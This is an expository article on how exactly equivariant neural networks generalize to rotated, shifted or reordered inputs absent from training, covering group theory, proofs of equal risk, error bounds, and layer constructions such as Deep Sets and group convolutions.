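# How exactly symmetric models generalize to transformed inputs absent from training

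## Transformations, symmetry and inputs outside the training data

An equivariant model is a machine learning model whose output changes in a known, matching way when its input is rotated, shifted or reordered. An invariant model is the special case in which the output does not change. Researchers build such models for molecules, tissue slides, satellite images and fluid flows, where the same object can appear in any pose and the pose does not affect the right answer. The property matters most when the training examples cover only some of the poses, because the architecture of an equivariant network makes its output on a familiar pose determine its output on a new one. An ordinary neural network has no such built-in constraint.

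Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, trained a plain convolutional network (an image classifier that slides small learned filters across the picture) on upright handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel scans. Averaged over four training runs, the network classified 99.20% of upright test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 43.17% when averaged over copies of the test set rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Since that average includes the upright copy, accuracy on the other three must average only about 24%. A second network of similar size, also trained only on upright digits, had filters arranged so that a quarter turn of the image cannot change its answer. It scored 97.86% both on the upright test set and over all four copies. The plain network's average on upright digits was higher, though the confidence intervals overlap.

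The drop occurs on medical images as well as digits. *SRE-Conv* (2025) reports that every baseline network lost significant accuracy when the test images were rotated, while a rotation-equivariant network showed no significant difference (p = 0.11). This is consistent with invariance, though a non-significant result does not prove there is no difference.

The same problem is easier to see with molecules. A computer stores a molecule as a list of atom positions, with three coordinates per atom. Rotating the molecule changes nearly every coordinate but leaves its energy unchanged. A network that works on the raw coordinates effectively receives a new input.

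### Groups, actions and orbits

Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, describe a group as a collection of transformations that one can compose and invert. Formally, a group meets four conditions: applying any two members in succession gives another member, the way one brackets a longer succession makes no difference, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations of the plane form a group, since rotating by 30 degrees and then by 50 is the same as rotating by 80, and turning back undoes any rotation. Translations, which add as vectors, and permutations (reorderings) of a list also form groups. Blurring a photograph does not belong to any such group, because no second transformation reliably restores the lost detail.

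A group action specifies how the members of a group transform a particular kind of data. It assigns to each member g and each input x a transformed input gx. The identity element must leave x unchanged, and applying h and then g must give the same result as applying their composition, gh. The same rotation can act differently on different kinds of data. On a molecule, it multiplies each atom's position by a rotation matrix. On a photograph, it moves the pixel values to new places without changing them. On a map of ocean currents, it moves each arrow to a new place and also turns the arrow. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) set out to forecast such currents in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*.

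*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) writes the action of a transformation g on an image or other signal x as (gx)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). The transformed signal's value at u is the original's value at the point that g moves to u. If g shifts everything by t, then (gx)(u) = x(u − t).

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) illustrates this with an MNIST "4", whose orbit under rotation is that same 4 at every angle. The orbit of a molecule under translation is the molecule in every possible location. The list (a, b, c) has six orderings in its orbit under permutation, while (a, a, b) has only three because swapping the two a's changes nothing.

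Because every transformation has an inverse, two orbits are either identical or share no members, so the group divides all possible inputs into separate orbits. Rotation about a fixed centre, for instance, moves a point along its own circle and never onto another. Knowing the symmetry therefore lets one extend an answer from one point to the rest of its circle, but not to other circles.

### Invariant and equivariant functions

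Wang and colleagues give the standard definitions. A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every member g and every input x. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. The g on the right acts on outputs, and it may act on them differently than on inputs. If every g leaves every output unchanged, equivariance becomes invariance.

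A molecule shows both, for all three kinds of transformation.

| Change to the input | Energy of the molecule | Force on each atom |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all the atoms together | unchanged | each force turns with the molecule |
| Shift all the atoms together | unchanged | unchanged |
| List the atoms in another order | unchanged | the forces appear in the new order |

The energy is invariant throughout, and the forces are equivariant. The action on outputs needs its own definition because, as the middle row shows, a shift moves the atoms but leaves the length and direction of the force arrows unchanged.

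Simple formulas are often invariant or equivariant without modification. Any quantity computed only from the differences between atom positions is invariant to translation, because a common shift cancels in each difference. A sum over atoms is invariant to permutation. Lippmann and Hamprecht show that Newton's second law is equivariant to rotation, since acceleration is the sum of the forces divided by the mass, and rotating all the forces rotates their sum in the same way.

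Most ordinary neural network layers are not equivariant. ReLU, one of their most common operations, replaces negative numbers with zero. Lippmann and Hamprecht apply it to the arrow (1, 1) and to the same arrow after a half turn, (−1, −1). ReLU leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (0, 0), whereas an equivariant operation would have produced (−1, −1).

### Equivariance error

The size of such a failure is the equivariance error, the measured difference between f(gx) and g f(x). Luu and colleagues use the relative form

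‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and they average it over the members of the group. For the ReLU example the difference (0, 0) − (−1, −1) has length √2, and so has the output (1, 1), which makes the error exactly 1, as large as the output itself. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, takes the largest absolute difference in any coordinate instead, so the error figures in the two papers are not on one scale.

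A model is exactly equivariant if its equivariance error is zero for every setting of its weights, apart from rounding. Luu and colleagues measured this error directly in an untrained three-block network, because accuracy cannot distinguish an exactly equivariant network from a very good approximation. Under quarter turns the error was about 10⁻⁷, the size of rounding error in 32-bit numbers. Over the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, it reached 0.32 by the third block.

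A model can have zero equivariance error and still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that outputs "seven" for every image is exactly invariant under any group of image transformations, but it classifies about one in ten handwritten digits correctly.

### Four angles or every angle

The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C₄. Combining any two of them gives another of the four. For example, rotating by 270 degrees and then by 180 gives 450, which is the same as 90. More generally, Cₙ is the group of n equally spaced rotations. C₄ is a subgroup of SO(2), the group of all plane rotations, meaning it is a smaller group inside it. SO(2) is continuous because the angle can be any number.

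A model's behavior at the angles in between depends on which of these groups it is symmetric under. A model that is invariant under C₄ must give the same answer at 0 and 90 degrees, and the same answer at 30 and 120, but its answers at 0 and 30 can differ. Under C₄, the single orbit that contains a digit at every angle splits into infinitely many orbits of four. The invariant network in the opening case is therefore not guaranteed to give a digit tilted by 30 degrees the same answer as the upright digit.

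The small group is still attractive for images, because a quarter turn maps a square grid of pixels onto itself and only rearranges the values, whereas a 45-degree turn lands between pixels and requires interpolation. Wang and colleagues used Cₙ instead of all rotations for their flow forecasts, arguing that for large n the grid is too coarse for the difference to show.

In three dimensions, it isn't possible to keep adding more angles. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that, apart from essentially planar groups, the only finite rotation groups are the rotational symmetries of the Platonic solids, and the largest of these, the icosahedron's, has just 60 members. Similarly, a grid can represent whole-pixel translations exactly but not fractional ones. A finite list always has a finite number of permutations, though ten atoms already have 3,628,800 orderings.

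### The shift along a symmetry

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training examples. The test distribution produces the inputs on which people evaluate or use the finished model. Textbook guarantees in machine learning assume the two are the same, and a difference between them is called a distribution shift.

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) defines this kind of shift formally. Let D be the distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct answer. For a transformation T, drawing a pair from D and replacing x with T(x), while keeping y, gives a draw from a new distribution, T(D). The error of a predictor h on T(D) is the probability that h(T(x)) differs from y, and the paper evaluates a predictor by its worst error over a collection of transformations.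 In the digit example, D is the distribution of upright digits and their labels, and the collection is the four quarter turns.

A set of transformations can include any maps, even ones that mask part of an image. A shift along a symmetry is the narrower case in which the transformations form a group and we know how the correct answer changes under each one. When a transformation g is applied to an input with correct answer y, the answer stays y for an invariant task and becomes gy for an equivariant one. For example, when a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

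This case is special because the group is known in advance. Montasser and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, some transformation turns any distribution of inputs into any other, so describing test inputs as transformed training inputs hardly restricts what they can be. The restriction comes from specifying the transformations beforehand and knowing how each one affects the correct answer.

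Real datasets have such gaps. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which tend to appear with the handle at the side. To measure how strongly a dataset favors certain orientations, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the original data from randomly rotated copies. If the data have no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than chance. QM9, a collection of small molecules, and ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, both had strongly preferred orientations. Some preferences are only conventions, such as the axes along which a database lays out its crystals, and a user with a different convention will unintentionally give the model rotated inputs.

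To test how a model generalizes to unseen transformations, one can train it on part of each orbit (the set of an input's transformed versions) and test it on the rest. Wang trains on a 90-degree wedge of orientations and divides the error at the worst unseen orientation by the error at the seen ones. An exactly equivariant model provably has a ratio of 1 when the task shares its symmetry. This means the model is no less accurate at unseen orientations than at seen ones, but its error can still be high. In Wang's three-dimensional experiments, the error was 0.43 at every orientation, a moderate result on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

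Exact symmetry gives no guarantee for most other distribution shifts. A kind of object absent from training lies on an orbit that contains no training example. So does a familiar object after the lamp has moved, because the shadows change and no rotation of the old picture produces the new one. A rotation-invariant classifier will give the same answer for every rotation of the new picture, but that answer may be wrong.

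Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the data to the training set, with the correct answers adjusted to match. This removes some of the distribution shift without constraining the model. In the digit experiment, it raised the plain network's accuracy over the four quarter turns from 43.17% to 96.32%. How much it helps depends on which transformations the copies include. *SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) describes conventional networks that failed on general rotations after training on digits projected onto a sphere and rotated about only one axis.

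Generalization along a symmetry also differs from sample efficiency, although the same papers often claim both. Sample efficiency concerns how many training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy, while generalization along a symmetry concerns which inputs that accuracy extends to. Wang and colleagues list the two as separate merits of their forecasting networks. According to Lawrence and colleagues, theoretical work on the benefits of symmetry almost always assumes that x and gx are equally likely in the data. Under that assumption, no pose goes unseen. Training the plain network on another million upright digits might well improve its accuracy on upright digits, but it would not constrain the network's output for a digit lying on its side.

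## The proof that performance carries over to transformed inputs

The guarantee that performance carries over to inputs transformed by a symmetry requires the model, the task and the loss all to have that symmetry. Under these conditions, the proof takes one line. The loss ℓ(u, y) measures how bad a prediction u is when the correct answer is y, and the risk of a model is its average loss over a distribution of examples.

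### What the proof assumes

The model f must be exactly equivariant, meaning that f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every element g of the group. A designer can ensure this before seeing any data.

The correct answers must transform in the same way, so that if y is correct for x, then gy is correct for gx. No architecture can make this true, and training data from a single pose usually cannot confirm it, because photographs of upright mugs are compatible with any labelling of upside-down ones. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) treats every known invariance as mandatory unless the training data contradict it. Upright digits contradict invariance to 180-degree rotation, because a rotated 6 looks like a 9 and the two have different labels. But if the data contain only one example from each orbit, they cannot contradict an invariance,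 and confidence in the premise has to come from elsewhere, such as physics. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) analyses models whose symmetry the task does not share, assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution.

The loss must give the same number when one transformation acts on both the prediction and the answer, so that ℓ(gu, gy) = ℓ(u, y). For an invariant task any loss qualifies, because g leaves the outputs unchanged. For forces, the squared distance between the predicted and true forces stays the same when both rotate, but the sum of the absolute errors in each coordinate can change. For example, an error of (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. Quarter turns leave the sum unchanged because they only swap coordinates and flip signs. In d dimensions a rotation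 can raise the sum by a factor of at most √d, so this loss weakens the guarantee but does not remove it.

Some losses change by a known factor when the inputs and outputs are transformed. Wang and colleagues use the root-mean-square error for their flow forecasts. Adding the same velocity everywhere doesn't change this error, because the added velocity cancels in the difference between forecast and truth. If a model is equivariant to scaling, doubling every velocity doubles its error but leaves its relative error unchanged.

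### The proof

For any example (x, y) and any g,

ℓ(f(gx), gy) = ℓ(g f(x), gy) = ℓ(f(x), y).

The first equality uses the symmetry of the model, and the second uses the symmetry of the loss. The left-hand side is the right quantity to compute because the task is symmetric, which makes gy the correct answer for gx.

Let R(f) be the risk on the original distribution, and let R_g(f) be the risk after g acts on every example. Averaging the line above over the original distribution gives R_g(f) = R(f). *LieAugmenter* (2025) states this equality for a test distribution in which one group element acts on all inputs and labels.

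The line holds separately for each example, which is stronger than equality on average. The transformation can differ from one example to the next, and it can depend on the input, the answer and even the model's weights. Suppose an attacker who knows the network picks, for each test image, the rotation most likely to fool it. The risk is still R(f):

E[max over g of ℓ(f(gX), gY)] = R(f),

where E stands for the average over examples (X, Y).

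An ordinary network has no such protection. It could misread a different quarter of the digits at each of the four quarter turns. Its error would then be 25% at every turn, but an attacker who chose the turn separately for each digit could raise it to 100%. The worst-case error that Montasser and colleagues use would still be 25%, because it applies one transformation to the whole distribution.

Since the loss is constant along the orbit of an example, the risk depends only on how often each orbit comes up. The risk therefore stays the same for any mixture of poses in the test data, provided the mixture of objects does not change. If the test set has twice as many large molecules as the training set, the theorem does not cover that difference. If someone measures the error of a rotation-invariant classifier on 2,000 upright images, the result and its confidence interval also hold for those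 images rotated by any angle in the group.

### A worked example

Suppose a point in the plane is labeled "outside" if its distance r from the origin exceeds 1, and "inside" otherwise. Rotating a point about the origin doesn't change its label. Suppose also that the training points all lie in the first quadrant, where both coordinates are positive, with their directions spread uniformly over the quadrant and r uniform between 0 and 2. On average, half of them are outside.

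One learner considers only rules on r and learns a slightly wrong threshold, classifying a point as outside if r > 1.1. It misclassifies the points with r between 1 and 1.1, which are 5% of the total. Another learner fits a straight line and classifies a point as outside if x₁ + x₂ > 1.3, which is close to the best rule of that form. The line cuts across the quarter circle and misclassifies 4.4% of the training distribution, so it does better than the first rule on training data.

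| Where the test points lie | Rule r > 1.1 | Rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First quadrant, as in training | 5% wrong | 4.4% wrong |
| Second or fourth quadrant | 5% wrong | 46% wrong |
| Third quadrant | 5% wrong | 50% wrong |
| Rotation chosen separately for each point to cause an error | 5% wrong | 54% wrong |

In the third quadrant both coordinates are negative, so their sum never exceeds 1.3 and the straight-line rule classifies every point as inside, which is wrong for half of them. In the last row, the attacker moves every outside point to the third quadrant and moves inside points with r above 0.92 onto the diagonal of the first quadrant, where the rule wrongly classifies them as outside.

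More training data from the first quadrant would not fix the straight-line rule, which is already nearly the best straight line for that quadrant. For rules that depend only on r, the first quadrant is more than enough, because every circle about the origin passes through it. Training points along a single ray from the origin would also have reached every orbit.

The theorem does not rule out that an unconstrained model could also generalize. A flexible network could learn a rule based on r from first-quadrant data, but the data would not favor that rule over others that fit it equally well.

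### The ratio of errors and their level

The theorem makes the two risks equal but doesn't determine how large they are, as the moderate error in Wang's experiments illustrated. In the table, the symmetric rule loses on the training quadrant, and its 5% error there carries over everywhere, as an error of 0.1% or 50% would have.

The proof does not depend on training, so the equality holds even for an untrained network with random weights. A ratio of 1.00 in a test of an exactly equivariant model therefore confirms that the code implements the symmetry but is little evidence of how good the model is. Wang makes the same observation and treats the repeated ratios of 1.00 as instances of one proposition instead of independent findings.

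### Vector outputs and repeated prediction

Wang's Proposition 1 applies the argument to a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. An encoder E turns the scene's state s into a vector called the latent. A predictor then predicts the next state's latent from this vector and an action a, such as a push. If F(s, a) is the result of these two steps and s′ is the state that actually follows, the prediction error is the vector F(s, a) − E(s′).

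Each g acts on latents through a matrix ρ(g). If the encoder and the predictor are both equivariant, then

F(gs, ga) − E(gs′) = ρ(g) (F(s, a) − E(s′)).

The error vector therefore transforms along with the scene. Its length stays the same only if ρ(g) is an orthogonal (length-preserving) matrix, such as a rotation or a reflection. Wang's error measure divides the summed squared errors by the summed squared change from E(s) to E(s′), and this denominator stays fixed for the same reason.

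An exactly equivariant model's error can change under a transformation if the action on the latent does not preserve lengths. Suppose a quarter turn sends the latent (z₁, z₂) to (−2z₂, z₁/2). Four applications return every latent to where it started, so this is an action of C₄, the group of quarter turns. But an error of (0, 1) becomes (−2, 0) after one turn and (0, −1) after two, so its length alternates between 1 and 2 and the squared error changes by a factor of four. For a finite group or for rotations, one can always choose coordinates in which the action preserves lengths. In Wang's models it already does, because the latent is a stack of ordinary two- or three-dimensional vectors that all turn together.

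*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) extends the result to repeated prediction, where the model's output becomes its next input. If the prediction after T steps from a transformed start is the transformed version of the prediction from the original start, applying an equivariant predictor once more preserves this relation, so by induction it holds for every T. The T-step error is then the same in every orientation, provided the actions turn with the scene and the real dynamics have the symmetry. The error may still grow quickly with T.

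The companion paper also shows that one need not check every transformation. If f is equivariant under g and under h, then

f(ghx) = g f(hx) = gh f(x),

so it is equivariant under their composition. For a list of ten atoms, nine swaps of neighboring entries generate all 3,628,800 orderings, and proving equivariance for those nine swaps proves it for every ordering. The proof has to hold for all inputs, though. A numerical check on a few hundred inputs is good evidence, but it does not establish an identity.

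The guarantee covers only the group of transformations for which all the premises hold, and this group can be smaller than the designer had in mind. Two blocks far apart on a table can each rotate without affecting the other. Once they touch, only rotating both together leaves the physics the same. Wang notes that the guarantee then covers only the joint rotation, and that a model has to learn how the blocks' relative arrangement affects the physics.

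### Closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, a robot acts, observes the result and decides again. Wang's controllers choose actions with a planner, which samples candidate action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and executes the start of the one predicted to end closest to the goal. An equivariant world model makes the robot perform equally well in every orientation only if the planner has the same symmetry.

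Wang's Corollary 1 adds this as a premise and proves the rest by induction. When the whole task, including the goal, is turned by g, an equivariant planner considers the same candidates as before, each turned by g. The model gives each turned candidate the same cost as the original, so the planner selects the turned version of the same action. If the world has the symmetry, the next state is the turned version of the old next state, and the same argument applies at the next step. The entire trajectory is therefore turned by g, and any error that does not depend on orientation, such as the angle between a block and its target, is unchanged.

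Ordinary planners break this premise in small ways. They commonly limit actions to a box, where each coordinate of a push must lie between −1 and 1. The largest push then has length 1 along an axis but about 1.41 along a diagonal. If a task is turned by 45 degrees, the robot can push harder in some of the task's directions and less hard in others, so the turned task is no longer equivalent to the original. The box is symmetric only under quarter turns (with reflections), whereas limiting the length of the push gives a disk, which is symmetric under all rotations.

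If the planner samples its candidates from a distribution with no preferred direction, the turned task has the same distribution of outcomes, but individual runs will differ. To get the same run turned by g, the random draws must be turned too. Wang did this for the planner with the disk limit. With the box planner, the model was still exact, but results on some individual tasks differed by as much as 34 degrees between orientations, although the average difference was consistent with zero.

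### Does constant error imply equivariance?

Equivariance implies constant error across each orbit. In the companion paper, Wang proves a converse as Lemma 2 and concludes that constant error characterises equivariant models. The lemma is correct, but it requires the predictor's error to be constant along orbits for every equivariant target function, and an actual task has only one.

Fix a point z and a transformation g, and choose an equivariant target whose value at z is f(z). Because the target is equivariant, its value at gz is g f(z). The predictor f has zero error at z, so by assumption it also has zero error at gz, which means f(gz) = g f(z).

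Constant error on every orbit for a single target does not imply that the model is equivariant. Suppose the true function on the plane is Φ(x) = x, and the model predicts x + (0.1, 0). The error is exactly 0.1 everywhere, and so constant on every orbit, but the model is not equivariant to rotation because its mistake always points to the right. Against another equivariant target, Φ(x) = 1.1x, the model's error varies within an orbit, from 0 at (1, 0) to 0.2 at (−1, 0).

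If there are two classes and every input in an orbit has the same label, a classifier that is right on the whole orbit or wrong on the whole orbit gives the same answer throughout, so it is invariant there. With three classes, a classifier can be wrong on the whole orbit without being invariant. For example, it might mistake a cat for a dog when the picture is upright and for a fox when the picture is on its side.

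Lemma 2 also requires the group to act freely, meaning that only the identity leaves any of the points in question fixed. Without this condition, one cannot choose the target's value arbitrarily. For example, every map from arrows to arrows that is equivariant under rotation of the plane must send the origin to itself, because rotation does not move the origin and so cannot move its image. A predictor that is equivariant everywhere else but sends the origin to (0.1, 0) still has constant error on every orbit for every such target, since the origin is an orbit with one member. Molecules whose atoms all lie on one line raise the same difficulty in three dimensions, because rotating them about that line leaves them unchanged. If the model is continuous and the exceptional points are isolated in this way, equivariance at the neighboring points extends to them.

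Wang concludes that no non-equivariant function has the guarantee. This is true if the guarantee must hold before anyone knows which symmetric task the model will face. An unconstrained network can still have constant error on one particular task. If it learned that task perfectly, for example, its error would be zero at every pose. But someone would have to verify the constant error for the trained network, whereas for an exactly equivariant network it follows from the construction.

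### Models that are only approximately equivariant

Many practical models are only approximately equivariant, and the proof has a version for them. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, which means that moving the prediction by a distance d changes the loss by at most L times d. By the symmetry of the loss, ℓ(f(x), y) equals ℓ(g f(x), gy). The loss at the transformed input is ℓ(f(gx), gy). Both score a prediction against the same answer gy, and the two predictions differ by exactly the equivariance error, f(gx) − g f(x). Averaging over examples gives

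|R_g(f) − R(f)| ≤ L · E‖f(gX) − g f(X)‖.

If the mean equivariance error is zero, the two risks are equal, as in the exact theorem. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, L is at most √2 when the outputs are logits, the raw scores a classifier gives to each class. A mean equivariance error of 0.05 can then change the risk by at most about 0.07. If an attacker picks g for each example, the bound must average each example's largest error over the group instead of its error at a fixed g.

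We can compute the right-hand side of the bound without labels for the transformed inputs, by measuring the risk on labelled data in the familiar pose and the equivariance error on unlabelled inputs. *LieAugmenter* in turn bounds the equivariance error by quantities that its training reduces, a label-consistency loss and the ordinary prediction error. This plausibly explains why the training works, but once the model exists, it is simpler to measure the equivariance error directly.

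The bound does not imply that a large equivariance error causes a large change in loss. For example, if rotating the image adds 100 to every logit, the equivariance error is large, but the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same.

Squared error is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows with the size of the mistake. Wang and colleagues instead use the triangle inequality to bound the root-mean-square error. The error on transformed data is at most |T| times the original error, plus the equivariance error, where |T| is the largest factor by which the transformation stretches an output. For a rotation, |T| = 1. For the rescaling that changes a flow's speed, size and duration together by a scale λ, they give |T| = 1/λ. They tested down to λ = 1/5, where the bound is five times the original error even for a model with no equivariance error.

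Accuracy needs a separate argument, since a tiny change in the logits can flip the predicted class. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next one. Suppose the transformation changes each logit by at most ε. In the worst case the top logit falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so the class cannot flip if the margin exceeds 2ε. With logits of 4.0 and 3.1, an ε of 0.4 leaves at worst 3.6 against 3.5, and the predicted class stays the same. An ε of 0.5 could turn them into 3.5 and 3.6, which flips it. Accuracy at the new pose therefore differs from accuracy at the old one by at most the share of inputs whose margin is 2ε or less. Like the equivariance error, that share can be measured without labels.

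Repeated prediction can amplify a small violation of equivariance. Theorem B in *Certified World Models* bounds the difference between the T-step errors in two orientations, and the bound depends on whether the learned dynamics magnify small differences. In a simplified case with one quantity, each step adds an equivariance error of size ζ and multiplies the discrepancy already present by a factor m.

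If m is 2, as in a chaotic system, the discrepancy after T steps can reach (2ᵀ − 1)ζ. It can pass 0.1 at the seventh step when ζ = 0.001 and at the twentieth when ζ = 0.0000001, so making the model ten thousand times more nearly equivariant adds only thirteen steps. If m is 1, the discrepancy can grow by ζ per step, and the same improvement increases the time it takes to reach 0.1 from 100 steps to a million. If m is ½, the discrepancy never exceeds 2ζ. When every violation is exactly zero, the discrepancy is zero for any m.

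### Why augmentation adds nothing to an exactly equivariant model

The pointwise identity holds for every setting of the weights, so for an exactly equivariant network with an invariant loss, the loss on (gx, gy) and the loss on (x, y) are the same function of the weights. They therefore have the same gradient, which gradient descent uses to update the weights. Lawrence and colleagues use this to prove that gradient descent follows the same path on two training sets that differ only in the orientation of each example, provided the starting weights and step sizes match. The transformation can differ from one example to the next.

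Suppose one copy of the rotation-invariant digit classifier from the opening case trains on upright digits, and another trains on the same digits after each is given a random quarter turn. If both copies start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order, they finish with the same weights, apart from rounding. Lawrence and colleagues add that the result covers most optimization methods, because the whole loss function is the same for both copies, not just its gradient at one point. Data augmentation therefore has no effect on this classifier, although it greatly helped the plain network in the opening case.

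Wang and colleagues had proved a similar statement for their flow models, including the case where the transformation multiplies the loss by a factor. With the root-mean-square error, rescaling an example by λ multiplies its gradient by λ, so adding rescaled copies only changes how much weight each example gets.

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) compares an equivariant network with an unconstrained one trained on augmented data, in the idealized setting where training takes infinitely small steps. If the loss is invariant and the unconstrained network starts with exactly equivariant weights, its weights stay equivariant, and the two networks follow the same training path. An ordinary network starts from random weights, which are almost never equivariant, so this result alone does not show that augmentation will lead it to an equivariant solution.

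Equal risk on original and transformed inputs does not imply that an equivariant model needs fewer training examples, because the equality holds however many examples the model was trained on. Only a comparison with an unconstrained model trained on the same data can show whether it does, and the answer depends on how the data are distributed.

A symmetric model can be less accurate than an unconstrained one on data like the training data, even when the task is perfectly symmetric. Lawrence and colleagues study ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalizes large weights, on data whose poses are not equally likely. They find that imposing invariance can increase the error on such data when there are more parameters than examples. The loss comes from features that are not invariant but correlate with invariant ones in the training poses, which only an unconstrained model can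 use as extra evidence. The unconstrained model may therefore be more accurate on the training poses, but only the invariant model's error is certain to stay the same when the poses change.

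## Layers and wrappers that make a model exactly symmetric

A designer can make a model exactly equivariant by building it from equivariant layers, or by wrapping an ordinary network in a procedure that makes the combination symmetric, such as averaging over poses or putting each input in a standard pose.

Building with symmetric layers works because the composition of two equivariant maps is equivariant. If f₁ and f₂ are the first two layers, then

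f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)).

Repeating the same step carries g through any number of layers. If the last layer is invariant, it removes g, so the whole network is invariant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the group must also act on the hidden layers, because the equation makes no sense unless g acts on the output of f₁. They also prove that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve equivariance whenever the group acts linearly, since gx + g f(x) = g(x + f(x)).

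Both the weighted sums and the activation functions must respect the symmetry, and for some symmetries this requirement is too strict. Uniform motion adds the same velocity everywhere in a flow, so subtracting 5 from a layer's input should subtract 5 from its output. ReLU breaks this rule because it maps 3 to 3 but −2 to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that a network of ordinary convolutions and activations can compute only affine functions (linear ones plus a constant) if every layer follows the rule. To avoid this limit, they subtract the mean from each small block of the input before the convolution and activation, then add it back.

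### Sums over a set

Permutations have the simplest construction. *Deep Sets* (2017) encodes each element of a set with the same network φ, adds up the codes, and applies a second network ρ to the total. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) writes this as

f(S) = ρ( Σ φ(s) ), with the sum over all s in S.

The codes φ(s) add up to the same total in any order, so f is invariant under every reordering, whatever φ and ρ compute. For example, f can compute the variance of 1, 2 and 6 if φ maps s to (1, s, s²). The codes then add up to (3, 9, 41), and ρ computes 41/3 − (9/3)² ≈ 4.67.

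The model evaluates φ once per element, even though the number of orderings grows factorially. The sum may have to be wider for larger sets, since it is ρ's only input. According to *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019), sums with p entries are enough to express every continuous invariant function on sets of at most p numbers. A narrower sum may lose information the task needs.

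Predicting forces requires one output per atom instead of one for the whole set. For each atom i, a message-passing network sums messages from the neighbors j. A shared network computes each message from the features of both atoms and the difference of their positions, xᵢ − xⱼ. Reordering the atoms therefore reorders the outputs in the same way. Shifting the whole molecule leaves the outputs unchanged because the network uses only differences of positions.

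### Rotated copies of a filter

An ordinary convolution applies one filter at every position, which makes it equivariant to shifts, at least away from the image's edges. It isn't equivariant to rotation, because a filter that responds to vertical edges stops responding to them when the picture lies on its side. Group convolution adds the missing copies of the filter. Lippmann and Hamprecht write its first layer as

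F(g) = Σ f(x) ψ(g⁻¹x), with the sum over all pixels x,

where f is the image, ψ is a learned filter, and g ranges over all shifts combined with the four quarter turns. Each filter thus produces four maps, one per orientation.

Suppose the four maps, for the filter turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, have the values (5, 1, 0, 2) at some pixel. If we turn the picture by 90 degrees, the pixel moves to a new place, and the values there are (2, 5, 1, 0). The filter turned by 90 degrees now gives the response that the upright filter gave before.

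In later layers the input already has four orientation maps, so each filter has an extra dimension of length four. For output orientation g, the layer turns the filter by g in the plane and also shifts its four slices cyclically:

F′(x, g) = Σ F(y, h) κ(g⁻¹(y − x), g⁻¹h), with the sum over all pixels y and orientations h.

The weight κ depends only on where y and h lie relative to x and g. Turning the picture turns all four together, so κ does not change. ReLU doesn't break the symmetry, because a quarter turn only moves numbers to other places in the array, and ReLU applies the same function at every place.

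At the end, the network takes the average or maximum over the four orientations. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses this step to get a segmentation map that rotates with the tissue slide or, by also pooling over positions, an invariant label for the slide. Pooling over orientations straight after the first layer would also give an invariant label, but it would discard the relative orientations of features. Later layers could detect an edge at each of two places but not whether the two edges are parallel.

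*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) notes that the extra dimension multiplies a filter bank's parameters by the number of orientations. Computation grows faster. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) expands the filter bank into all its rotated copies and runs an ordinary convolution with the result. Its plain baseline had 20 channels per layer, and a layer from 20 channels to 20 has 400 small filters. A group convolution from 10 channels to 10, each with four orientations, also learns 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 filters, but it expands them to 40 × 40 = 1,600 when it runs, so it does four times the arithmetic with the same number of parameters.

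These layers are exactly equivariant to quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts, as long as no stride or pooling step breaks the symmetry. Adding orientations between the quarter turns increases computation in proportion to the number of orientations, and an infinite group has to be truncated to a finite set of transformations. Wang and colleagues keep seven scale factors between 1/3 and 3, so their scale equivariance is only approximate.

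### Arrows as features

A network can also store features that are arrows, which turn when the input turns. Such networks are called steerable. Their filter K(v) is a matrix at each offset v, and it converts the feature type of the input into that of the output. Let ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) be the matrices by which g acts on the two types. The layer adds up K(v) f(p + v) over the offsets, and comparing this sum before and after a rotation gives the condition

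K(gv) = ρ_out(g) K(v) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient, though they write it with the inverse on the other matrix.

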